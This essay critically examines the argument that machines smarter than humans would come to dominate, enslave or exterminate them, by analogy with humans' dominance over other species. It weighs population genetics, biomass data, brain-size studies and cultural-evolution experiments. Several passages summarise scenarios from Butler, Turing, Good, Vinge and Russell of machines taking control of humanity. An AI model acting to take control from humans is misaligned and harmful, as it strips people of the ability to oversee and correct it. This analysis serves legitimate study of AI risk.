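# Can we assess whether intelligent machines would exterminate or enslave humans? The argument from the evolutionary success of intelligence

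## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

The argument from the evolutionary success of intelligence is an argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), based on the position of humans among the animals. Humans have spread over almost all the land on Earth, and their decisions about farming, hunting and building now determine what happens to most other large animals. Proponents attribute this success to intelligence, culture and technology. They infer that machines with more of all three would come to have the same power over humans that humans have over other species. The argument does not require the machines to be hostile, since most of the people who cleared the forests where gorillas live had nothing against gorillas.

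Samuel Butler made a version of this argument in *Darwin among the Machines*, published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. The argument has no standard statement, and it is easy to slide from the conclusion that humans would lose control of their future to the much worse conclusions that machines would enslave them or kill them all. How likely any of this is, and whether anyone can tell, depends on which conclusion is meant and on the steps that lead to it.

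### The argument in steps

1. Intelligence, culture and technology let humans spread over the Earth and displace other species.
2. Intelligence, culture and technology therefore have enormous selective value.
3. Machines may come to have more of them than humans have.
4. The party with more of them ends up deciding for the party with less, whatever it intends.
5. Humans would therefore be subordinate to such machines, and might also end up enslaved or extinct.

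The argument's wording is a reconstruction, since "selective value" is a term from population genetics and the writers best known for this line of thought made their case in other words. Hans Moravec, then at Stanford University's AI laboratory, came closest in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978). He wrote that intelligent machines, "however benevolent", threaten human existence because they are "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". A niche is the set of resources and conditions on which a species lives, so his worry was competition. He thought a machine only as clever as a person would cost less to make and keep, so the same resources would support more machines than people, and makers could tailor each machine to its job. He also thought machines have a faster way of improving, because they improve through intelligence, language, culture, science and technology,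 while biological species improve through DNA, sex and death.

Step 1, that humans spread by these means, is a claim about the past, and step 2, about selective value, is a biological interpretation of that past. Step 3 is a forecast about machines. Step 4 is a general rule about any two parties, and it is where the argument moves from a biological fact to a claim about power.

"Culture" in these steps means cumulative culture, the knowledge and skills that people pass on by learning and improve over generations until no individual could invent them alone. A "smarter machine" is an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all tasks that matter for gaining and using resources. The definition has to be this demanding because outperforming a human at one task is not enough. Moravec reports that a chess program won a game against David Levy in August 1978, but the win gave it no power over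 Levy outside the tournament.

This strict definition makes step 3 harder to reach and step 4 easier to believe, since a party that is better at gaining resources will presumably end up with more of them. But step 4 still needs a reason why the gains, or the decisions about them, would not stay with the humans. A fund manager may be far better at investing than her clients and still not own their savings. Moravec himself described machines as obedient slaves by design, and a machine that gathers resources for its owner makes the owner richer.

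### Selective value

Selective value is another name for fitness in the population geneticist's sense: the average number of surviving offspring or copies that a variant leaves, usually relative to its rivals. Suppose a variant makes up a share p of a population and has fitness w. Its share in the next generation is

p′ = p × w / w̄

where w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population, with each variant weighted by its share. A variant with above-average fitness gains ground, and one with below-average fitness loses it.

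Suppose one individual in a hundred carries a variant, and carriers leave 1.1 surviving offspring each while everyone else leaves 1.0. Average fitness is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1.0 = 1.001, so after one generation the variant's share rises from 1% to only 0.011 / 1.001, or just under 1.1%. But the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation (the average cancels out of the ratio), so carriers pass half the population after 49 generations and 99% after 97. An "enormous" selective value would mean a far larger gap in fitness than this, or a modest gap that persisted for a very long time.

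The formula compares variants within one population. Humans and mammoths were never variants of one population, so the fact that humans displaced other species does not directly measure the selective value of anything. A defender of step 2 should argue that our ancestors who were better at learning, sharing and making things left more descendants, and that humans displaced other animals as a result. This claim is reasonable, but it needs its own evidence about how humans spread.

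The formula also describes only each group's share of the total, not its absolute number. If there are a hundred humans and one machine, and in each period the humans exactly replace themselves while the machines double, then after ten periods there are 1,024 machines and still a hundred humans. The human share has dropped from 99% to about 9%. Moravec recognized this when he wrote about industry in space, where he expected machines to multiply faster than people without people necessarily becoming fewer. Low relative fitness ends in extinction only if the number of humans itself falls, for instance because the machines use up something that humans need. Moravec's claim about a shared niche would have to explain that fall, and it is an additional claim about resources.

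### From fitness to power

Fitness also differs from power. Farmers breed vast numbers of sheep for wool and meat, so domestic sheep are very fit by the formula, but farmers still decide where they live and when they die. Steps 1 and 2 could therefore both be true without showing who would control whom. The argument depends on Step 4 to show that, and the main support for Step 4 is the single case of humans.

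Moravec's own survey of clever animals shows how weak that support is. He counted octopuses, birds, whales and elephants among evolution's separate inventions of intelligence, and concluded that intelligence develops naturally and without improbable leaps. That supports step 3 but not step 4, because elephants and the larger whales have brains several times the size of ours and survive largely because humans let them. The "more" in step 4 has to mean more of the whole combination, including tools and shared knowledge, and not just a bigger brain. Nobody can tell from the human case how much each ingredient contributed.

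Stephen Cave, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, argues that the concept of intelligence is heavily value-laden because people have long used it to justify the dominance of men over women, colonisers over the colonised, and one supposed race over another. His point suggests that "the cleverer party rules" may sound like common sense for reasons that have little to do with evidence. It does not refute step 4, which predicts who will end up deciding without claiming that they have a right to.

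The phrase "whatever it intends" is included to answer an obvious objection, which Mark Pagel (2015) puts most plainly in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*. Pagel, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Reading, holds that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive, or more accurately to reproduce, and that computers do not mind being switched off. This objection seems strong against a story in which machines seize power out of ambition, but weaker against one in which machines have no ambitions and humans hand power to them.

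Moravec told a story of that second sort, in which societies and economies face evolutionary pressure just as organisms do. He argued that those that automate grow richer and expand, and that a country that halted its technology would succumb to rivals that had not. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reasoned in the same way about laws against intelligent machines. He thought the economic and military advantage of each advance is so compelling that a ban merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. In both accounts, competition between humans drives the handover. This gives step 4 a mechanism to which Pagel's point does not apply, but it also makes the outcome depend on human institutions, which humans can sometimes change.

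### Subordination, enslavement and extinction

Subordination means having one's future decided by another party. A subordinate can still be comfortable, as a well-fed pet is. Enslavement is subordination in which the stronger party forces the weaker to work for it. Extinction is the death of every human. It is distinct from the loss of human control, because an AI system could contribute to a disaster that killed everyone without first having governed anyone.

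So enslavement implies subordination, but humans could be subordinate without being enslaved or going extinct. Enslavement and extinction also exclude each other, because extinct humans cannot work. An argument that made both more likely at once would need to explain when a machine would want human labour and when it would not. Step 5 therefore makes two claims of very different strength. If steps 3 and 4 hold and someone builds the machines, subordination follows. Enslavement and extinction only "might" follow, and the first four steps do not establish how likely either is.

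Informed people can largely agree that humans will decline and still disagree widely about whether they will survive. Alexander Kruel interviewed researchers about AI risk between 2011 and 2013 (Gyrodiot 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). He asked for the probability that self-modifying AI, without proof of its safety, would cause human extinction within a hundred years. Michael Dyer, a computer scientist, called the loss of human dominance a foregone conclusion and thought humans would escape extinction only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them. Peter Gacs, who works on the theory of computation, also thought humans might become irrelevant, but he put the probability of extinction near 1%, partly because nobody needs to eradicate an irrelevant species.

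Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, treats AI as a small technical domain within human automation and concludes that it cannot replace humanity as a new species would. Xie sees the danger in misuse. AI has instrumental rationality (skill at finding means to an end) but lacks value rationality (judgement about which ends are worth having). Someone who held this view could reject step 4 and still fear human extinction, so refuting the evolutionary argument would not by itself show that AI is safe.

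### From Butler to Russell

Butler's 1863 letter, signed "Cellarius", treats machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He put usefulness to man in place of natural selection. He wrote that humans were creating their own successors by giving machines a self-regulating power that would be to machines what intellect had been to the human race. He expected people to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to people, and thought they would probably be better off.

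His reason for this cheerful forecast was that machines would need humans to feed, repair and breed them. He noticed that this would no longer hold if machines ever became able to reproduce by themselves. Near the end of the letter, he called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. The tone is mock-solemn, and it is hard to know how much of it he meant. He discussed both subordination and enslavement in the letter, but not the extermination of humans by machines.

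Alan Turing took this idea from Butler in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He expected machine thinking to surpass human powers soon after it started, since machines would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, citing Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He gave no further argument for the step from superior thinking to control.

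In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism for step 3, in a passage that Vinge quotes. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought that someone would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century. Moravec, reasoning by analogy from the pace of evolution, expected truly smart machines by 2010.

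In Moravec's ending, unlike Butler's, the machines spread through the universe and leave humans behind, more outclassed than ruled. He suggested that this might not be so bad, since the machines would carry human culture with them. He proposed that people who disliked being left behind could have their minds copied into computers.

Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of such a machine. It would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He thought human extinction was possible, and perhaps not the scariest possibility. He also imagined minds equal to a human's serving as components of larger systems, some of them doing nothing but signal processing. These minds need not be biological humans, so this is not strictly the enslavement of humans. Vinge wrote that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two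 after such machines arrived, and the one he offered was the rise of humankind.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave that analogy its current name, the gorilla problem. As the essay *The selfish machine* reports it, gorillas are at the mercy of humans despite being stronger, and humans could likewise be at the mercy of a superintelligent AI. The essay objects that natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas but need not shape an AI. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), which builds on Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, still defends the argument and extends it to extinction, warning that an intelligence vastly beyond ours could end humanity without malice.

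Russell's gorilla is a less comforting comparison than Butler's horse. In 1863, an owner had a reason to feed a horse because it worked for him. Gorillas do no work for humans, and depend on humans choosing to leave them some forest.

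## How much did intelligence and technology help humans spread?

We can test the claim that intelligence, culture and technology let humans spread over the Earth and displace other species by counting people and animals. The counts leave no doubt that humans spread. But most of the population growth came long after human brains reached their present size, and growth alone cannot show that intelligence has enormous selective value.

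### Population

*Circling the drain*, a paper on the extinction crisis, puts the human population at about 4 million 11,000 years ago, around the beginning of farming. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* puts it at about 600 million in 1700 and more than 8 billion in 2023. The population has therefore grown about two-thousandfold since farming began.

If a population grows from N₀ to N₁ in t years, its average yearly growth rate is

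r = ln(N₁ / N₀) / t

If a population grows from 4 million to 8 billion in 11,000 years, its growth rate r is ln(2,000) / 11,000, or about 0.07% a year. That is just under 2% per generation of 28 years, or about one extra person each generation in a village of fifty. The 4 million is an informed guess, but the result does not depend much on it. Starting with 5 million people 12,000 years ago and ending with 8.3 billion today gives 0.06% a year, or 1.7% per generation.

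| Period | Start | End | Growth per year | Growth per 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 years ago to 1700 | 4 million | 600 million | 0.05% | 1.3% |
| 1700 to 2023 | 600 million | 8 billion | 0.8% | 25% |
| 1800 to 2023 | 1 billion | 8 billion | 0.9% | 30% |
| 11,000 years ago to 2023 | 4 million | 8 billion | 0.07% | 2.0% |

The human population doubled about eleven times as it grew from 4 million to 8 billion. The first seven doublings took more than 10,000 years and happened before 1700, and the rest took about three centuries. A species can therefore spread this far without a vast advantage, because even growth as slow as one extra person per village in a generation adds up over thousands of years.

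Growth was slower still before farming. *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses* gives our species an age of about 300,000 years, and people have farmed for less than 4% of that time. Nobody knows how many people there were at the beginning, but if there were 10,000, reaching 4 million by the start of farming would have taken average growth of only 0.002% a year. The same paper notes that humanity later grew from one billion to eight billion in barely two centuries.

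On these figures, growth became roughly twenty times faster with farming and another twenty times faster after 1800. Human brains did not get bigger at either point, so brain size cannot explain why growth sped up. People's knowledge and ways of getting food did change, which suggests that culture mattered more than individual cleverness. A large brain did not guarantee survival either, since Neanderthals died out with brains about as big as ours.

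### The weight of humans and other mammals

Ecologists compare species of different sizes by their biomass, the total weight of all living members. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) estimates the biomass of humans at about 390 million tonnes and that of livestock at about 630 million. Its estimate for all wild land mammals is 20 million tonnes, or about 3 kg for each person alive, and for wild marine mammals 40 million.

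The estimates for wild mammals are rough. Greenspoon and colleagues give a range of 13 to 38 million tonnes on land and 20 to 80 million at sea. Researchers have global counts for only about 6% of land mammal species, although those species make up most of the weight. Santini and colleagues used local population densities instead and got 55 million tonnes on land for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered that ten species account for about 85% of this weight and that the method gives populations far above the scientific consensus. Even with 55 million tonnes on land, wild mammals would make up less than a tenth of the weight of all mammals.

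Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) collects estimates for earlier dates. The table shows them in millions of tonnes. The human figure for 10,000 years ago comes from multiplying 4 million people by 50 kg each.

| Date | Wild land mammals | Humans and domesticated mammals |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | almost none |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | about 0.2 |
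| 1850 | 50 | 200 |
| Today | 20 | 1,000 to 1,100 |

The total mass of wild land mammals fell by about 100 million tonnes over this time, while that of humans and their animals rose by about ten times as much. Taking over the food and land of wild mammals can explain only a small part of that gain. Our World in Data attributes the rest to new sources of energy and food: fossil fuels, synthetic fertilizer, more productive crops, and land cleared to keep livestock more densely than wild animals would live. Moravec expected intelligent machines to compete with humans for a single niche. Humans enlarged their niche as they spread, but wild land mammals still lost most of their total mass.

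The pre-human baseline is the weakest part of this comparison. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that journalists and campaigners have largely ignored the baseline's uncertainty and, as the title indicates, that people have underestimated how many plant-eaters there used to be. If so, wild mammals have declined by more than the table shows, and humans have added less to the total.

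*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a later study from the same research group as the 2023 estimate, includes marine mammals in its historical figures. It puts the biomass of all wild mammals in the 1850s at about 200 million tonnes, roughly equal to that of humans and domesticated mammals then. The Weizmann Institute of Science reports that human biomass has since risen by about 700%. Marine mammals have lost about 70% of their biomass over the same period. Only about 2% of their species are recorded as extinct, so a species can lose most of its members to a more powerful one without disappearing.

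Biomass, like fitness, is a poor measure of power. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) found that humans make up only about 3% of animal biomass. Termites and one species of Antarctic krill each have about the same total biomass as humans, and cattle have slightly more.

Milo (2025) measured how much animals move, counting both their weight and the distance they cover. By this measure, humans on foot move about six times as much as all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined. When vehicles and other transport are included, humans move about forty times as much. Technology therefore multiplies human movement by between six and seven, in addition to the effect of a population of eight billion.

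### The loss of large animals

Humans changed the animal world when there were still very few of them. Bar-On and colleagues report that around half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kg disappeared between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Ritchie (2021) counts more than 178 large mammal species lost. Many of these disappeared before farming. When farming began, all humans together weighed about 0.2% as much as all wild land mammals.

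Bar-On and colleagues write only that human activity "contributed" to these extinctions, and the climate was also changing as the last ice age ended. But if humans did much of the damage, they did it by hunting and burning, with stone tools. This supports the claim that intelligence and technology give power over other species, but it gives little support to the claim about selective value, because the population of hunters who helped exterminate the mammoth was growing at a rate close to zero.

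### Why growth is not selective value

A species can grow in number without selection favouring any particular trait, because a trait's selective value depends on how well those who have it reproduce compared with others in the same population. For example, if half of a population of 1,000 people have a useful skill, and everyone leaves 1.1 surviving children after farming arrives, the population grows by 10%. The skilled are still half of it, so the skill has no selective value. If a drought comes instead, and the skilled leave 1.0 surviving children while the others leave 0.8, the population shrinks to 900, but the skilled share rises to 56%.

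Most animal populations stay near the limit their food supply sets, so their average growth is close to zero however well adapted they are. The fact that large-brained humans were rare for a long time therefore does not show that intelligence was useless to them. Likewise, two centuries of rapid population growth do not show that clever people had more children than others.

Better evidence that intelligence had selective value comes from the history of the brain. The biologist Ernst Mayr wrote in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996) that our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 5 million years ago, that their brains began to expand less than 3 million years ago, and that the modern human brain is less than 300,000 years old. Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of ours. If our ancestors' brains started at a similar size, they tripled in about 100,000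 generations.

Brains use a great deal of energy, so they are unlikely to have kept growing for 100,000 generations unless individuals with larger brains left more descendants. Selection therefore very probably favoured larger brains in our lineage. But a tripling over that time is an average increase of about 0.001% per generation. This could have come from a tiny, lasting advantage or from a larger one mostly cancelled by the disadvantages of a big brain, and we cannot tell which from the average pace.

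James Miles, who writes on evolutionary theory, thinks that this process has ended for good. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), he argues that once brains were complex enough for shared ideas, culture replaced kinship in holding human groups together, and natural selection had nothing left to act on. He concludes that evolution could not make humans any cleverer or, for the same reason, make another species cleverer than humans. This does not follow, because selection needs only inherited differences that affect how many surviving children people have, and culture can change which differences matter without removing them. Miles is more convincing when he describes how odd human intelligence looked to the founders of the theory. He quotes Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, on the need to explain facts that, according to the theory,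 "ought not to happen".

### Brain size and survival in other animals

If intelligence is generally useful, it should help other species as well. We can test this with birds, because people have carried them to new countries for centuries, and some established themselves while others died out. *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (Sol, Duncan and colleagues, 2005) examined more than 600 such introductions. Birds with large brains for their body size tended to do better, even after the researchers allowed for how much effort people had put into each introduction. The larger-brained species also invented new ways of feeding more often, which may explain why they coped better.

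*Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) reports that other researchers have found the same pattern in mammals. It also found the pattern in reptiles and amphibians, in every region it compared except Australasia, six of the seven. Larger brains also seem to help birds that stay in their native range. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* compared adult mortality across 220 species and found that it was lower in those with larger brains.

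Other studies found no such advantage. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* examined which species of escaped or released parrots bred in the United States. Brain size made no detectable difference, and the only factor that did was how long ago the species first arrived. This is weak evidence against Sol's result, because the paper describes its model as cursory and all parrots have fairly large brains.

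The evidence from islands is more of a problem, because the birds arrived there without human help. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* reconstructed the brain sizes of almost 3,500 ancestral birds. The ancestors of island colonists had no larger brains than the ancestors of birds that stayed on the mainland. Small-brained pigeons and rails are common colonists, and so are large-brained crows and parrots. Island birds have larger brains today mostly because they evolved them after arriving. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of island behaviour, lists a similar result for 40 species of crow and raven, in which brain size did not predict which species reached islands.

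These findings are compatible because a bird that people release in a new country only has to find food and avoid predators, while a bird that colonizes an island by itself has to get there first, which probably depends more on strong wings or a storm than on intelligence. The benefit after arrival also depends on the place. Birding Wire reports that Trevor Fristoe and Carlos Botero found that large brains help birds survive in variable environments, but often evolved in stable ones. Botero acknowledges that brain size is an imperfect measure of cognition.

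Animals with large brains also tend to breed slowly. Large-brained mammals usually have long pregnancies and bear few young at once, so their populations recover slowly after losses. Whales have some of the largest brains on Earth, but whalers killed them faster than they could reproduce.

These studies support a modest version of step 2. A larger brain often helps an animal in unfamiliar conditions, but it also uses more energy and slows breeding. None of the studies found an advantage close to the one humans now have, which comes from abilities that brain size does not measure.

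### Mayr and Sagan on whether selection favours intelligence

The best-known argument over the value of intelligence began in 1995, when a small newsletter, *Bioastronomy News*, published an exchange between Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Sagan thought that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. In *The Astrobiological Cat*, Slijepcevic summarizes Sagan's side as the view that nature rewards smartness.

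Mayr replied that life on Earth refutes it. He estimated, admittedly as speculation, that as many as 50 billion species have existed, and that only one of them became intelligent enough to found a civilization. Bacteria were the only life on Earth for about 2 billion years without producing intelligence, and millions of plant and fungus species have survived without it since. Mayr argued that traits favoured by selection tend to evolve repeatedly, as eyes and bioluminescence have each done scores of times, whereas high intelligence has evolved only once.

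Mayr saw only two explanations for this. Either selection does not favour high intelligence at all, or high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire. Step 2 of the evolutionary argument is false if the first explanation is right, but it could still be true if the second is, because a trait can be very rare and still very valuable to whoever has it. Mayr's examples mostly support the second explanation. He pointed to the energy that brains need, and to a theory that our ancestors had to leave the trees completely before mothers had their arms free to carry helpless babies whose brains were still growing.

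Moravec counted several separate origins of intelligence where Mayr counted one, mostly because they used different thresholds. Moravec included the moderate intelligence of an octopus or a crow, while Mayr accepted that birds and many mammals have some intelligence but counted only the highest level. Modest intelligence evolved repeatedly and the highest level only once, as one would expect if both are useful but a little intelligence takes few resources and a lot takes many.

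Sagan's better replies were about how to count. Bacteria did evolve intelligence, he pointed out, in the sense that some of their descendants are human. He also objected that Mayr wanted it both ways. If one planet is enough to generalize from, then intelligence arises on living planets with billions of years to spare, since the Earth has about 5 billion left. If one planet is not enough, then the figure of one in 50 billion proves nothing either. This objection applies to anyone who uses the human case to show what intelligence does, including proponents of the argument about machines. (It is also no accident that the species asking the question is one that succeeded.)

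Mayr had noted that only one of at least twenty human civilizations developed radio. Sagan replied, almost in passing, that the same civilization also led in weapons, and asked whether the Aztecs might eventually have built radio telescopes if Europeans had not destroyed their civilization. A slightly more capable species or civilization may eliminate its competitors before they catch up. If so, high intelligence may have appeared only once partly because of its power. This is closer to step 4 of the evolutionary argument than anything else in the debate. But Sagan offered it only as a possibility, and the Europeans who overpowered the Aztecs were no more intelligent than they were, so the example is much stronger evidence for the power of weapons than for the power of intelligence.

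### When technology reduces the number of its users

In almost every rich country today, women have fewer than about 2.1 children on average, the number needed for each generation to replace the last. If the average settled at 1.5, each generation would be about 71% of the size of the one before, and without immigration the population would fall to just over a third of its size in three generations. By the geneticist's measure of fitness, which counts offspring, these people are unfit, even though they are some of the best-educated and best-equipped people who have ever lived.

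This is a problem for step 2. Intelligence and technology help people get what they want, and they may want only one child. Contraception, for example, is a technology that lets people have sex without leaving descendants. So when a species can choose how much to reproduce, success no longer has its usual link to reproduction. This happens without any loss of power, since the countries with low birth rates are mostly not the weak ones.

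A defender of step 2 might answer that low fertility cannot last. If a minority of 1% goes on having three children per woman while everyone else has 1.5, the ratio of the minority to the rest doubles each generation. The minority would become the majority after seven generations, or about two hundred years, if its descendants kept having as many children. Population growth could well resume in this way, but selection would have favoured the wish for a large family, and the minority would not need to be cleverer or have better machines.

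Technology can also destroy the species that develops it. According to Brin in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Sagan warned that a young and rash intelligent species can bring disaster on itself or its planet. Mayr thought that all civilizations are short-lived. Sagan expected the lasting ones to be those that used technology to protect themselves, for example from asteroids. He put the chance of an impact that would destroy civilization at about 1 in 2,000 per century, and he thought natural selection removes civilizations that never learn to find and deflect asteroids.

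Mayr asked how the survivors of earlier impacts could have been selected for skill in electronics. He had a point, because what Sagan called "selection" is only survival. Selection in the ordinary sense requires many rivals that reproduce and pass on their differences, and Earth has one technological civilization with no offspring.

Suppose that technology removed the risk from asteroids but created a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a civilization would destroy itself. The new risk would be almost 10% per century, about 190 times the asteroid risk, and the civilization would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Humans have had nuclear weapons for about eighty years, which is too short a time to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year from one a hundred times smaller.

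## Was it individual intelligence or shared culture?

Researchers who study cultural evolution attribute the success of humans more to cumulative culture than to individual intelligence. If they are right, a machine more intelligent than any person might still lack most of what made humans powerful.

### How culture accumulates

Cultural accumulation starts with faithful copying. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) describes an experiment in which adults showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake held the wrong way, so that many sweets slipped between the tines. The chimpanzees flipped the rake over and got more sweets, while the children tended to copy the bad technique.

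Copying like this is sensible, even if it looks foolish, because a learner often cannot tell which steps of a technique matter. Bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, becomes edible after long leaching and toasting. As *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains, amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years. Copying every step protects a cook who might stop too early if she trusted her own judgement.

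The next ingredient is small improvements. Many are lucky accidents, and as Levy points out, it takes little intelligence to see that one bow shoots better than another. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of worse versions first.

Larger populations and contact between groups also help. More people have more ideas, and a technique that many people know is less likely to be lost when one of them dies. People can specialize, so nobody has to learn everything the group knows.

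After enough generations, a group has tools that no member could have devised. Levy's example is the winter equipment of the Inuit. They stretched, scraped, moistened and re-stretched caribou skins, then sewed them into parkas that kept heat in but let moisture out. They wore three different layers of stockings and two kinds of boots. Their snow houses stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, and the walls stayed near freezing, so they did not melt.

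In 1846, two British ships under Sir John Franklin became stuck in the ice at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. The crews were well equipped, and Franklin was on his fourth Arctic voyage. The Netsilik Inuit regard the island as rich in resources, but every member of the expedition died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there about fifty years later and survived, because the Netsilik taught him many of their skills. The comparison is not quite fair, since Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had a crew of six. Still, none of Franklin's men worked out in time the survival skills that Netsilik children learned growing up.

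### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, young children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If humans have a special gift for learning from others, children should outperform apes on social tasks first. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.

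Each participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total over several days. The physical tasks were about space, quantities and causes. In one, participants had to keep track of a hidden reward while the experimenter moved it. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a solution the experimenter had demonstrated. The table shows the share of correct responses.

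| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children did much better on the social ones. The overall social score depends heavily on one type of puzzle, since about two-thirds of the children's lead comes from the copying task, which each participant tried only three times. The difference in copying is still not in doubt, because about a hundred children and a hundred chimpanzees took part.

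Humans also designed the tests and demonstrated the solutions, which may have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues answer that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that the demonstrator's species mattered. They take more seriously the possibility that the distinctive human ability is to grasp hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children also beat the apes at three of the four tasks about causes.

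Chimpanzees and toddlers may have tied on the physical tasks because the tasks were too crude to reveal differences in their physical intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as apes on the tests, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens match apes on a similar set. Herrmann and colleagues attribute humans' later lead in physical reasoning to what children learn from their culture, but children's brains also keep maturing, and a test at one age cannot separate the effects of culture and maturation.

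### Group size and the upkeep of skills

If skills depend on the group, small groups should have trouble keeping them. Maxime Derex, an evolutionary biologist then at Montpellier, and his colleagues tested this in 2013 with 366 male students, as Science News Explores describes in *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They first watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, which was harder to make. They then drew one or the other in each of 15 rounds, and the game scored each design by how much food it would catch. After every round, players saw their teammates' designs and scores.

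Most players began with tools worse than the ones in the video. Groups of 8 and 16 ended with tools at least as good as the video's. Groups of 16 did no better than groups of 8, so the benefit of a larger group seems to level off.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups actually performed worse. In *Derex et al. reply*, Derex and colleagues (2014) estimated that a lone player would have ended up making only arrowheads with a probability of 0.8. If players act independently, the chance that at least one member of a group of n still makes nets is

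1 − 0.8ⁿ

This is 36% for a pair, 59% for four players, 83% for eight and 97% for sixteen. The results did not differ significantly from what such independent players would produce. Individuals in larger groups were slightly more likely to make nets, but this could easily have been chance. So large groups kept the harder skill because more people could retain it, and nobody in them had to be cleverer.

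Other experiments disagree about whether it helps to see more people's work. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014), in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, gave people a jigsaw and showed them either one or three half-finished attempts by earlier players. Results improved over the generations only when people saw three attempts. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a similar result for tying complicated knots, where learners with five people to learn from did much better than learners with one.

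But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* found that people's paper planes improved over the generations only when each person saw one earlier plane, not two or four. The extra planes may have overloaded their memory, making it hard to pick out what to copy. Those who saw one plane improved about as much as people who practised alone, so culture added very little in this test.

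### The Tasmanian dispute

The best-known model of skill loss is in the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. Henrich argued that over about 8,000 years, Tasmanians lost a series of skills, probably including the ability to make bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

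In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. A typical copy falls short by an amount α. Copies also vary, with a spread β, so a few learners surpass their teacher, and a larger population contains more of these lucky few. The average skill z changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where N is the number of people who learn from one another and ε is a constant, about 0.58. Skill grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − ε). For a skill with α/β = 5, this takes about 83 people. For a harder skill with α/β = 7, it takes about 620. If a population shrank from 2,000 to 200, its members would go on improving at the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, though each of them was as clever as before. (The numbers are invented.)

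Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, objected that the model requires people to find and copy the most skilled person, and that population size stops mattering if they copy only their parents or whatever most people do. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original paper had covered this. If people copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole right-hand side of the model's equation is multiplied by p. This slows change but doesn't move the threshold unless p is exactly zero. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues are right about the mathematics, and it would be very strange if people never copied anyone more skilled than their parents.

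The critics have a stronger case on the field evidence. The paper on paper planes cites a review of the archaeology that argues Tasmanians lost only simple bone tools and still made more complex things, including clothes and canoes. That contradicts part of Henrich's list. Evidence from other societies is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups, but other studies by Collard found no such link.

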